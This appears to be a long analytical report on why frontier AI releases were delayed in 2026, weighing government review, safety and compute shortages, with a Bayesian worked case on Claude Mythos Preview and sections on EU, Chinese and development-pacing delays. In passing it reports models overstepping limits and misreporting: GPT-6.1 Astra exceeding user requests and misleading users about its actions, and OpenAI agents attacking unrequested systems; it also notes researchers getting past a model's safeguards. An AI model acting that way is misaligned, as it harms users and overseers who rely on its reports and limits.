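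OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 began to return. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) told customers that, at the government's request, only a small group of trusted partners would have access at first. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reported that there were 20 partners. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* pointed out that this request came from the White House, while the order to Anthropic had come from the Commerce Department.

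Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to The Information. But Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported a milder description from OpenAI, which said it shared names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI seems to have treated that feedback as permission. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI began the public release on 9 July, after the administration had approved it.

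OpenAI said it did not want this process to become the "long-term default", but called the limited preview the strongest path to wider availability. Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to a Reuters report on TechCentral. OpenAI could legally have refused, but the request had much more force because the government had forced its main rival's best models offline two weeks earlier. OpenAI was also negotiating the review framework with the same administration.

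It is less clear how long the request delayed the public release. Roytburg and Nolan reported that safeguard testing would continue for two more weeks before the launch, which would have meant waiting until about 10 July. The request caused almost no delay if OpenAI would have waited for those tests anyway, but a 13-day delay if it would otherwise have launched on 26 June and continued testing afterwards.

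OpenAI's announcement supports both readings. The company attributed the limited preview to the government, but also cited the model's greater abilities and doubts about what tests can detect as reasons for a "phased release". A launch plan from before the request would show which reading is right. Without one, we know the request influenced the release, but it could have changed the date by anywhere from nothing to nearly two weeks.

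A chip shortage explains the preview poorly. OpenAI held back all three sizes of GPT-5.6, including Luna, which cost a fifth as much per token as the flagship, Sol. A developer short of chips would normally want its customers to move to a cheaper model. OpenAI was also evidently willing to admit a shortage. In the same announcement, it said that few customers would at first get a very fast version of Sol, planned for Cerebras chips, because capacity was still growing.

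### What changed after August

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Forlini (2026) reported that officials went through it with several large technology companies in Washington on 4 August. The threshold for covered models is classified but the framework itself is not. An official told Axios that the White House still had no obligation to broadcast it to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

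Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports some details from people who attended the briefings. The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the developer must limit its employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and maintain detailed logs.

The framework does not apply to open-weight models, so government review is a poor explanation when one is late. For a closed model, an assessor can check how much the company's staff used it during the 30-day review, when use should be low. If employees used the model freely throughout the weeks when the company said officials were reviewing it, the review either did not happen in those weeks or did not follow the framework.

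CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that companies did not have to say whether they had taken part, so outsiders can't conclude from a company's silence that there was no review. Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), one source said the framework depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces".

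Critics think this makes the word "voluntary" misleading. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described a letter from more than 25 organisations on the left and right asking the White House to publish the rules. Officials had shown the rules to selected companies, mostly leaving out smaller and open-source developers. A small company that delays a model because it does not know the rules is acting out of its own caution, even if a large rival with the same release date is going through an actual review.

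In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior US official called this "our policy with every new frontier model". Earlier that month Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners and said that nobody outside the United States had access. One would expect government influence to produce this kind of restriction, but Anthropic may have been responding to a request or anticipating one, and the restriction alone doesn't show which.

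The administration then turned to how companies run themselves. Six developers signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) described as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In October, Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the task force carrying out the accord might let the industry set up its own standards body. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the task force and the companies agreed on 3 December that the companies would hire external auditors by 31 December and, by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal controls and aim to hold a board-level review. None of these steps requires a company to get permission for a release.

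Congress may make approval a legal requirement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before every release of an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford think this would largely formalise what the administration already does. Until a bill passes, a developer that says it "needed approval" for a US release should be able to name a specific order, and if it can't, it chose to wait.

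Developers still cancel releases for their own reasons, so not every late model of autumn 2026 was held up by government review. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* reported that OpenAI dropped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for as early as October. In internal tests, the model had gone beyond what users asked for and misled them about what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety cited these failures, and the report mentions no government order or request.

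### European launches that came late

US companies have often blamed European Union law when they launched AI products late in the EU. The EU's AI Act does not require developers to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model, and the best-known delays involved other laws. For each delay, an assessor can ask whether the law required it, whether rivals launched under the same law, and whether the company later launched the product without a change in the law.

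| Product | Launch elsewhere | Launch in the EU | Law or reason involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | 21 March 2023 | 13 July 2023 | Data protection law |
| Meta AI, an assistant | April 2024, in over a dozen countries | 20 March 2025 | Data protection law |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | 28 October 2024 | 31 March 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 image models | 25 September 2024 | None; the licence excluded EU users | "Unpredictable" regulation |

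Bard's delayed EU launch comes closest to a delay that the law required. European data protection law obliges companies to assess the risks of some uses of personal data before they begin, though they do not usually need a regulator's approval. In June 2023 the Irish regulator said it had not seen Google's assessment, and Google postponed the launch it had planned for that week. OpenAI was already offering ChatGPT under the same law, although the Italian regulator had forced it offline in Italy for about four weeks that spring. Google launched Bard in July after adding privacy information and controls. Because the law had not changed, it explains the final month, when Google was working to satisfy the regulator, better than it explains the earlier months of the delay.

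In June 2024 the Irish regulator asked Meta to hold off for the time being on training its models on Europeans' public posts. Meta agreed and delayed launching its AI assistant in Europe, saying that without this data it could offer Europeans only a second-rate one. The request covered only training, so Meta could still have launched an assistant trained on other data, as it eventually did in March 2025. An opinion on AI training that European regulators published in December 2024 may have made Meta more confident, but the law had not changed.

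Apple's case is more favourable to the company, because the law it blamed probably did influence its decision. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to open parts of their systems to competitors. Apple said in June 2024 that this could force it to weaken privacy and security, and that it would hold back its new AI features in Europe. The Act does not ban such features, and Google, whose Android system is also subject to it, was offering its Gemini app on European phones that month. But Apple let Europeans use Apple Intelligence on Macs in October 2024. The Act's rules applied to Apple's iPhone and iPad systems but not to its Mac system, whereas an unfinished model or a shortage of servers would have affected Macs too.

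That is still not a legal requirement. In October 2024 Apple announced that the features would reach European iPhones the following April, and it kept to that schedule even though the Act had not changed. Apple may have needed the time to work out how to comply. It may also have wanted European customers to complain to their politicians about the law. The dates are consistent with either explanation.

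Meta's caution with its Llama models is the clearest example of a company acting in expectation of rules. Meta cited the unpredictability of European regulation, and an unpredictable rule does not yet require anything. The French company Mistral published Pixtral, an open model that could also interpret images, two weeks before Llama 3.2 came out. However, the two companies did not face the same legal risk, because Mistral did not have Meta's large store of Europeans' photographs and posts or its history of disputes with regulators. Meta's fear may have been sincere and even sensible, but Meta made the decision itself.

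### Registration in China

China has the approval step that the EU lacks. Its rules on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require a service to pass a security assessment and register its algorithms if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, that covers almost any public chatbot. The assessment is largely about content. For example, under a technical standard from 2024, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and may refuse no more than 5 percent of a set it ought to answer.

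Baidu, a Chinese search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 but let in only invited users. It opened the service to everyone on 31 August, 168 days later and 16 days after the rules took effect. Several other developers, including SenseTime and Baichuan, opened theirs the same day. Companies with different models and chip supplies were unlikely to be ready on the same day by chance, so the regulator's approval almost certainly determined the date. Baidu also reported that Ernie Bot answered more than 33 million questions in the first 24 hours after it opened to everyone, so it had plenty of serving capacity by then.

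The law formally covered only part of the delay. In April the government published a draft that proposed a security assessment before launch, and until August Baidu was partly waiting for rules it expected. The delay in the first weeks after March may also have had ordinary causes, such as testing or too few servers.

Meta AI's arrival without a change in the law suggests that the law had not required the delay. The same inference doesn't work for Ernie Bot, because China's rules allow the regulator to grant permission, so a legally required delay can end without a change in the law. The assessor should therefore look for the date of registration. If a service opened within days of registering, registration probably determined when it opened, while a gap of several months suggests another cause.

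Registration has also become routine. The regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, so the rule alone cannot explain why one company is much later than its rivals. The rule covers only services offered to the public in mainland China, so developers can use a model internally or sell it only abroad without registering it. Registration is therefore a poor explanation when a Chinese model, such as DeepSeek's R2, is not released in any country.

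## Claude Mythos Preview as a worked case

Claude Mythos Preview is a useful case because the public evidence points to several causes at once. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, it said Mythos was too risky for general sale, while sceptics suspected the company had too few chips to serve everyone.

### What happened and when

Anthropic reported in the model's system card that early signs of strong abilities had worried it during training. For the first time, it spent 24 hours checking a new model for dangerous behaviour before letting its staff use it widely. Staff began using an early version on 24 February.

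| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Staff begin using an early version | 0 |
| 26 March | A leak reveals the model, which some customers are already testing | 30 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces access for 11 outside launch partners and more than 40 other organisations | 42 |
| Late April | The White House opposes adding about 70 organisations | About 65 |
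| 6 May | Anthropic announces the SpaceX chips, and Mythos stays restricted | 71 |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends the programme to about 150 more organisations | 98 |
| 9 June | Any paying customer can use Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards | 105 |

The 105-day figure overstates how long Anthropic held back a finished model, because the February version was an early one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, described a leaked draft of the launch announcement in which Anthropic wrote that training was complete. The public waited 75 days from the leak on 26 March.

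Launch partners waited much less than other customers. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* notes that they had already used the model for several weeks by 7 April. The post argues that this early access probably required Anthropic, under its own policy, to publish its risk analysis sooner, although the policy did not define a public deployment. Restricted access therefore began in March, and Anthropic disclosed it on 7 April.

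An assessor also has to decide which capability was delayed. The public got the model's general skills in programming, research and office work on 9 June, but in November Anthropic was still reserving the model's full cyber abilities for vetted customers. A shortage explains the cyber restriction poorly, as the comparison of Fable 5 with Mythos 5 showed. It is much harder to tell why the public had to wait from 7 April to 9 June for the general skills, so the rest of the case covers that period.

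### Evidence for a safety decision

Anthropic found in testing that Mythos Preview could independently discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. The Next Web reported that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises and was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

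The number of flaws is less impressive than it looks, because any new way of searching for bugs tends to turn up old ones that earlier tools missed. Lee noted that some outside analysis had questioned how large an advance Mythos was. The ability to turn a flaw into a working attack is more worrying, because few people have that skill. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported a test in which Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a flaw in the core of Windows, although the flaw was already public.

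The terms of access fit a safety motive well, because Anthropic chose organisations that maintain important software and limited them to defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic also set a condition for wider release. In a passage of the April announcement quoted by Willison, it said it first had to develop safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs, and would try them on a less risky Opus model. It seems to have followed this plan. In June, Anthropic compared Fable's safeguards with those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and noted that the older Opus 4.6 had none that blocked cyber requests. Willison, an independent programmer who was not one of the trusted partners, found the security risks credible and thought the delay was a reasonable trade-off.

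Dario Amodei has said that Mythos used a "very tiny fraction" of Anthropic's compute. That agrees with the earlier estimate that the partners' credits would occupy at most about 1 percent of one large site on recent chips. But Mythos used so little partly because Anthropic restricted it, so his statement is almost no evidence about whether Anthropic could have served the public, though it is good evidence that it could serve the partners.

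A footnote in the system card complicates the safety explanation. Anthropic wrote there that its decision to withhold the model did not stem from the requirements of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. So no rule written before the test results required the decision. Critics can fairly reply that a discretionary decision is easier to use as cover for a shortage. But a company looking for cover would have done better to blame the policy than to publish a footnote ruling it out.

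Anthropic wrote in the card that the decision was "largely" due to the model's cyber abilities, which leaves some room for a second reason. Lee, however, summarised Anthropic's position as purely a matter of safety.

The events of early June are the hardest to reconcile with the safety explanation. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that general access would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built yet. A week later it released Fable 5 with safeguards it described as robust enough. It could hardly have built and tested them in that time. Anthropic may have drafted the 2 June statement weeks earlier. It may also have accepted a lower standard, because on 2 June it was looking for safeguards that were both strong and precise, and the ones it launched blocked many harmless requests.

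If imprecise safeguards were acceptable in June, a sceptic can ask why Anthropic did not launch with them in April. The best reply is that even imprecise safeguards have to withstand determined attackers. Researchers at Amazon got past even Fable's heavily tested safeguards, and an untested version in April would probably have done worse. Still, no public evidence shows when the safeguards became good enough.

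### Evidence for a shortage of compute

The best evidence that compute mattered comes from Anthropic's leaked draft. In the draft, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and said it was working to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". Anthropic wrote this before critics accused it of hiding a shortage, so it was not answering them. In the same draft, Anthropic planned a slow release, starting with cyber defenders, because of the security risks. Anthropic had therefore put both reasons in writing at least 12 days before the announcement.

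A developer with plenty of chips can still charge a high price for a model that is expensive to run, so a high running cost does not prove a chip shortage. But the draft made efficiency a condition for general release, and prices later moved as one would expect if Anthropic had met that condition. Between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, prices fell by 60 percent, from $25 to $10 for input and from $125 to $50 for output. If prices followed costs exactly, the same chips could serve 2.5 times as many tokens. Prices rarely follow costs exactly, though, and a model withheld only for safety could also have become cheaper over the same two months. The price fall supports the draft but does not show that cost determined the release date.

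Anthropic was also visibly short of compute for its existing models. It had tightened peak-hour limits in late March, and its services often failed. Ben Thompson, an analyst who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, argued in *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* that offering Mythos widely would have taken chips from customers Anthropic already struggled to serve. The problem would have been worst with flat-rate subscribers, who pay nothing extra for heavier use.

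Thompson's argument better explains why subscribers did not get Mythos than why businesses paying per token did not. Anthropic could have sold the model to any business at $125 per million tokens, or at twice that, and let the price limit demand. OpenAI had done much the same with GPT-4.5, and Anthropic later favoured businesses that paid per token when it launched Fable 5. Anthropic did not sell Mythos this way in April, which suggests that something besides the number of chips was stopping it.

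The Financial Times, covering a White House meeting with Amodei that Axios dated to 17 April, reported that a wider release was waiting until Anthropic could serve the model reliably. This is stronger evidence than Thompson's inference from Anthropic's general troubles because it concerns Mythos itself. It is still compatible with the safety explanation, since a company can need both reliable service and working safeguards.

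Other reports of a shortage add less evidence than their number suggests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) described a note that OpenAI sent after the Mythos announcement. The longer version of the story in The Edge Singapore shows that OpenAI cited Thompson for the suggestion that compute had influenced the restriction, so counting Thompson's article and the note separately would count one inference twice. Both the note and the memo in which OpenAI's revenue chief criticised Anthropic's compute supply came from a direct competitor. According to The Decoder, the revenue chief also used the memo to accuse Anthropic of building its story on "fear, restriction" and elite control.

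Pouladian (2026) argued most strongly for scarcity in *The Compute Confession*. On the day of the announcement, his newsletter told investors that the real constraint was hardware and that Anthropic could not afford to run its own model. Nine weeks later, Anthropic was selling a model of the same class to any paying customer at a much lower price. This is evidence against a lasting inability to run the model, but not against a temporary shortage. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* recorded a theory that new compute deals had made the June release possible. The dates fit that theory as well as they fit the explanation that safeguards were finished.

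A shortage can also be limited to one kind of chip. A very large model has to be spread over many chips that exchange data quickly, and it may run slowly or at great expense on systems not built for this. Anthropic could have had spare chips overall but too few that suited Mythos. Nobody outside the company has the figures to check this.

### The White House objection

In late April Anthropic wanted to expand access from about 50 organisations to about 120. The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed the plan, and an official confirmed this anonymously to Bloomberg. According to The Next Web, officials opposed it because they feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic could serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use of the model. The National Security Agency was among the users.

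The security worry was reasonable, because a small group from a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos on the day of the April announcement, and every added organisation would give intruders another possible way in. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reported that David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, and other officials believed Anthropic had less compute than its competitors and expected its new supply deals to take time to help.

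Anthropic responded to a report about adding 70 organisations by saying that compute was "not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional participants with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. The reply should not be read as a claim about serving millions of customers, but it is believable for 70 organisations. If they used as much compute as the existing partners, the programme's use would grow 2.4-fold, from a very tiny fraction of Anthropic's compute to one that is still small. But officials may have worried less about average use than about outages at busy hours, which Anthropic's customers had been complaining about for weeks.

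The government was partly acting as a customer protecting its own access. Reports of the objection mention no legal power, so it counts as a request. Anthropic still had good reasons to respect it. The company was fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain label in court, and the meeting on 17 April had been a sign that relations with the White House were improving.

On 2 June Anthropic announced access for about 150 new organisations, more than twice the 70 that the White House had opposed. The company said this followed several weeks of work with the government, its partners and the security industry. Each new organisation had to meet security requirements first. The White House's objection may have delayed the 70 organisations by about five weeks. SpaceX's chips also began to arrive during those weeks, so the dates alone cannot show whether officials changed their minds about security or stopped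 worrying about capacity.

The objection is a weaker explanation for the public's wait. Anthropic was not proposing a general release in April. When it released Fable 5 in June, the government suspended access three days later, so the June date is very unlikely to have depended on satisfying officials.

### Combining the evidence with Bayes' rule

An assessor could weigh all this by intuition, but it is easy to give too much weight to whichever fact came last. Bayes' rule is a formula for updating the probability of a hypothesis in the light of evidence:

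P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability the assessor gives hypothesis H before seeing the evidence E. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing E if H is true. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, and dividing by it makes the results for all the hypotheses add up to 100 percent. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of H after seeing E.

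For Mythos, three hypotheses cover the main dispute about the period from 7 April to 9 June:

- **Safety alone:** Anthropic had enough compute for a general release and held the model back because of the danger.
- **Compute alone:** Anthropic would have released the model if it had had the chips.
- **Either sufficient:** The danger would have kept the model restricted even with plenty of chips, and the shortage would have done so even without the danger.

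Suppose the assessor starts with priors of one-third each. The likelihoods below are illustrative and based on judgement, not measurement, so readers who disagree can substitute their own.

| Evidence | Safety alone | Compute alone | Either sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access limited to defence | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Still restricted after new capacity | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Reports of serving limits | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
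| **Product of the three** | **0.128** | **0.042** | **0.294** |
| **Posterior** | **28%** | **9%** | **63%** |

Vetting gets a low likelihood under compute alone because a developer that only lacks chips would more naturally use caps, queues or high prices. The second row, which refers to the weeks after the SpaceX deal, gets 0.3 under compute alone rather than near zero because Anthropic may have used the new chips for other products. In the third row, safety alone gets 0.2 because journalists and rivals might have suspected a shortage even if none had affected Mythos.

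The priors are equal, so they cancel out. The three products add up to 0.464, and dividing each product by that total gives the posterior. For either sufficient, for example:

0.294 ÷ 0.464 = 0.63, or 63 percent

Given these numbers, Anthropic most likely had two obstacles, each enough on its own to hold the model back. Neither would then qualify as a cause under the but-for test, as with the two merging fires.

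### How far the result depends on the numbers

The reports of serving limits favour "either sufficient" over "safety alone" by three to one, while the other two rows slightly favour "safety alone", by 0.8 to 0.7 each. An assessor might think such reports would have been fairly common whichever explanation was true, because Anthropic was publicly short of compute for its other models and OpenAI had an interest in spreading the theory. The likelihoods in the third row might then be 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. This modest change reverses the order of the two leading explanations. The posterior becomes 48 percent for "safety alone", 7 percent for "compute alone" and 46 percent for "either sufficient" (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding).

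Both the original and the revised numbers are reasonable. The leaked draft is the main reason to prefer the original ones. The press would probably speculate under any hypothesis, but a company that saw only a safety problem would be less likely to write that it had to make the model more efficient first. However, the draft mentions high cost and not a lack of chips, which favors the revised numbers.

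We can also ask whether each obstacle would have been enough on its own to keep the model restricted. Safety would have been enough under both "safety alone" and "either sufficient," which have a combined probability of 91 percent with the original numbers and 93 percent with the revised ones. The probability that compute would have been enough falls from 72 to 52 percent with the revision, so its role remains uncertain.

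Equal priors are less neutral than they appear, because the hypothesis that either cause was enough on its own counts towards both. The assessor therefore began with a 67 percent probability that the compute shortage would have been enough on its own. The evidence moved that to 72 percent, or down to 52, so it is nearly useless for deciding whether the shortage was serious enough to matter. It was much more informative about safety, for which the same probability rose from 67 percent to over 90.

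Multiplying the three likelihoods also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis. If safety alone is true, for instance, learning that access was vetted must not change the probability that the model stayed restricted in May. This assumption is doubtful, because a company that has built a vetting programme is likely to keep it for a while, whatever its original reason. To allow for this, an assessor could raise the second likelihood under compute alone from 0.3 to 0.6, which would raise the probability of compute alone from 9 to 17 percent.

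Counting related reports separately causes the worst errors. If the assessor treated Thompson's article and OpenAI's note as independent and gave each the likelihoods in the third row, the probability of safety alone would fall to 11 percent. The table shows how this and other changes affect the result.

| Change to the calculation | Safety alone | Compute alone | Either sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
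| None | 28% | 9% | 63% |
| Reports of serving limits at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 | 48% | 7% | 46% |
| Continued restriction more likely once vetting exists | 25% | 17% | 58% |
| Continued restriction left out | 22% | 19% | 58% |
| Reports of serving limits counted twice | 11% | 13% | 76% |
| Prior of 60% for compute alone, 20% for each of the others | 23% | 23% | 54% |

The last row describes someone who began as a firm sceptic. The same evidence would cut that person's confidence in compute alone from 60 percent to 23 percent.

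The calculation omits Anthropic's claim that compute was not a constraint because including it would change little. A company would be likely to say this if it were true and fairly likely to say it if it were false. If the probability of Anthropic making the claim is 0.9 under safety alone, 0.6 under compute alone and 0.8 under either being sufficient, including it raises the probability of safety alone from 28 to 31 percent.

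The three hypotheses also leave out commercial motives. Thompson suggested that restricting Mythos would make it harder for rivals to distil the model, which would help Anthropic keep its prices high. He also saw a benefit in selling only to companies able and willing to pay a great deal, although at first Anthropic largely covered its partners' usage with credits. The fear of distillation fits the dates better, since Fable 5 came with blocks on both distillation and cyberattacks. Anthropic also had less to lose by waiting because it was ahead of its rivals. On 2 June it still expected many other companies to need 6 to 12 months to match Mythos. An assessor who takes these motives seriously should add a fourth hypothesis and divide the remaining probability among the other three.

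### "Both", and what the critics got right

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the White House on AI in 2025, attributed the restriction to both safety and compute. The calculation broadly supports him, but his explanation fits more than one history. Both obstacles may have lasted until early June. Or the compute shortage may have been enough to prevent a launch in April and then eased in May, leaving the safeguards to determine the launch date. In the second history, Anthropic withheld the model, in the strict sense, only for the last few weeks.

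The critics were right to doubt that safety was the only consideration. Anthropic had written about the cost of serving Mythos in its own draft, was rationing its other models, and later limited subscribers' use of Fable 5 because capacity was limited. Their argument was weaker when they treated the shortage as proof that the danger was a pretext. A company can be short of chips and worried about cyberattacks at the same time, and a shortage would not require it to restrict customers to defensive work.

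Thompson did not go that far. He mocked Anthropic's habit of advertising its models by their dangers and compared the company to the boy who cried wolf, but he noted that the wolf does come in the story. He supported using Mythos to fix flaws before attackers found them. After trying Fable 5, he wrote in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that he could accept the case for the cautious release. He changed his mind about whether the danger was real, which doesn't undermine his point about the cost of compute.

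### Records that would settle it

Nearly all the missing evidence is inside Anthropic, and most of it consists of dates.

| Record | What would point to safety | What would point to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly test results for the safeguards | They reached the launch standard only in June | They reached it in April or May |
| Capacity plans for a public launch | Enough suitable chips were available well before June | The plans show a shortfall until June |
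| Drafts of the April announcement | Staff removed the passage on cost because the problem was solved | Staff removed it although the problem remained |
| Partners' quotas and waiting times | Partners could use as much as they wanted | Partners regularly ran into limits |
| Correspondence with the White House | Officials asked mainly about misuse | Officials asked mainly about capacity |

The first two records matter most because together they would show which obstacle ended last. For example, if enough chips were available from 20 May but the safeguards did not meet the launch standard until 9 June, the last 20 days of the wait would be due to safety under the but-for test.

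Anthropic could publish the dates the safeguards passed or failed without revealing how they work. The capacity plans are more sensitive, since they would show competitors how many chips Anthropic had and what it used them for. But an outside auditor could check the plans and report only the date when there were enough chips.

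## Judging claims that development itself has been slowed

With Mythos, outsiders at least knew that a finished model existed, what it cost and who could use it. They can check much less when a developer says it has slowed its research. A training run has no customers or price list, and the original plan is an internal document. If a company announces that it will start training its next model in January instead of November, outsiders can't tell whether it had planned to start in November.

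A claim that development has been slowed also needs a baseline. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, but a developer can go more slowly than it had planned and still go faster than it did the year before. Anthropic was probably doing both in late 2026.

### Proposals and actual delays

Dario Amodei set off the debate on 12 September 2026 with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that AI was speeding up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments then seek wider agreement, including with authoritarian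 states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first of these, which could help verify a slowdown but does not itself slow development. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, publicly agreed with Anthropic's CEO the same day. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

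Anthropic went further on 30 November. It had postponed pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported the delay and several smaller steps. The table separates these steps from the proposals.

| Date in 2026 | Statement or step | Effect on development |
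|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei's essay and his rivals' support | None by itself |
| November | OpenAI's chief scientist proposes common limits | None until developers agree on a limit |
| 30 November | Anthropic postpones pre-training to January | A delay, if the November plan was real |
| 30 November | Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to improve later ones | A small delay for each new model |
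| 30 November | Anthropic reports a later full internal deployment of one model and a pause in general releases | The first may slow research, while the second mainly affects customers |
| 30 November | Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose flexible limits on superintelligence | None by itself |

Tom's Hardware reported that in June Anthropic said it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would merely change who was in the lead. Five months later it postponed a run on its own, which suggests either that it had changed its mind or that the delay set the company back less than the June statement implied.

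The evidence of a deliberate slowdown at OpenAI is weaker. The pauses that Parrack reported may have resulted from a safety problem or from a fault in the software or the data centre, and a pause would count as pacing only if OpenAI could have avoided it. A spokesperson said in November that new safety requirements "could" slow OpenAI's releases, but this statement is also about products rather than development.

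### How much six weeks amounts to

METR's assessment of Anthropic provides a baseline for the delay. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to the long extracts in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Suppose Anthropic would have kept up that pace for another year, and the delay costs it six full weeks of progress:

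1.9 × (46 ÷ 52) = about 1.7

Anthropic would be improving its models more slowly than it had planned, but still about 1.7 times as fast as it did before October 2025.

The real loss could be smaller, because Anthropic has not stopped its smaller-scale research. Amodei acknowledged that this would make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The loss could also be larger, because Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security progress by January. It had also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. These transfers are better evidence of a slowdown than the postponed date, since they take people away from capabilities research whether or not the November plan was firm. Anthropic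 also reported fixing more than 18,000 security issues, but that number means little without knowing how serious they were.

Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. An assessor should also ask whether the chips were ready. Anthropic expected the last of the additional SpaceX capacity by December, and a large run may have to wait for the whole cluster. If Anthropic planned to start on 15 November, the last chips were ready on 15 December and the security work ended on 1 January, the security work would account for only the last 17 days of a 47-day delay. Delivery records would show when the chips were ready, but outsiders don't have them.

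The effect of Anthropic's 14-day wait depends on how often new models arrive. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, or one every five or six weeks. At that rate, researchers would be without the newest model for more than a third of the time, though they could still use its predecessor. Amodei recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90 days, which at the same rate would always keep researchers at least one model behind.

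### OpenAI's pre-training figures

If developers published a common measure of progress, outsiders would not have to rely on announcements of delays. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. During pre-training a model learns to predict the next token of a text, and perplexity measures how badly it does so on text it was not trained on. Its logarithm is:

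log-perplexity = −(1/N) × sum of ln(pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the test, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores are better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one-half would score −ln(0.5) = 0.69. Pachocki reported scores on OpenAI's internal code. The last column of the table converts them into the average (geometric mean) probability of the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

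| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will go beyond until they reach a concrete safety milestone, such as a replacement for monitoring models through their written reasoning. But he did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

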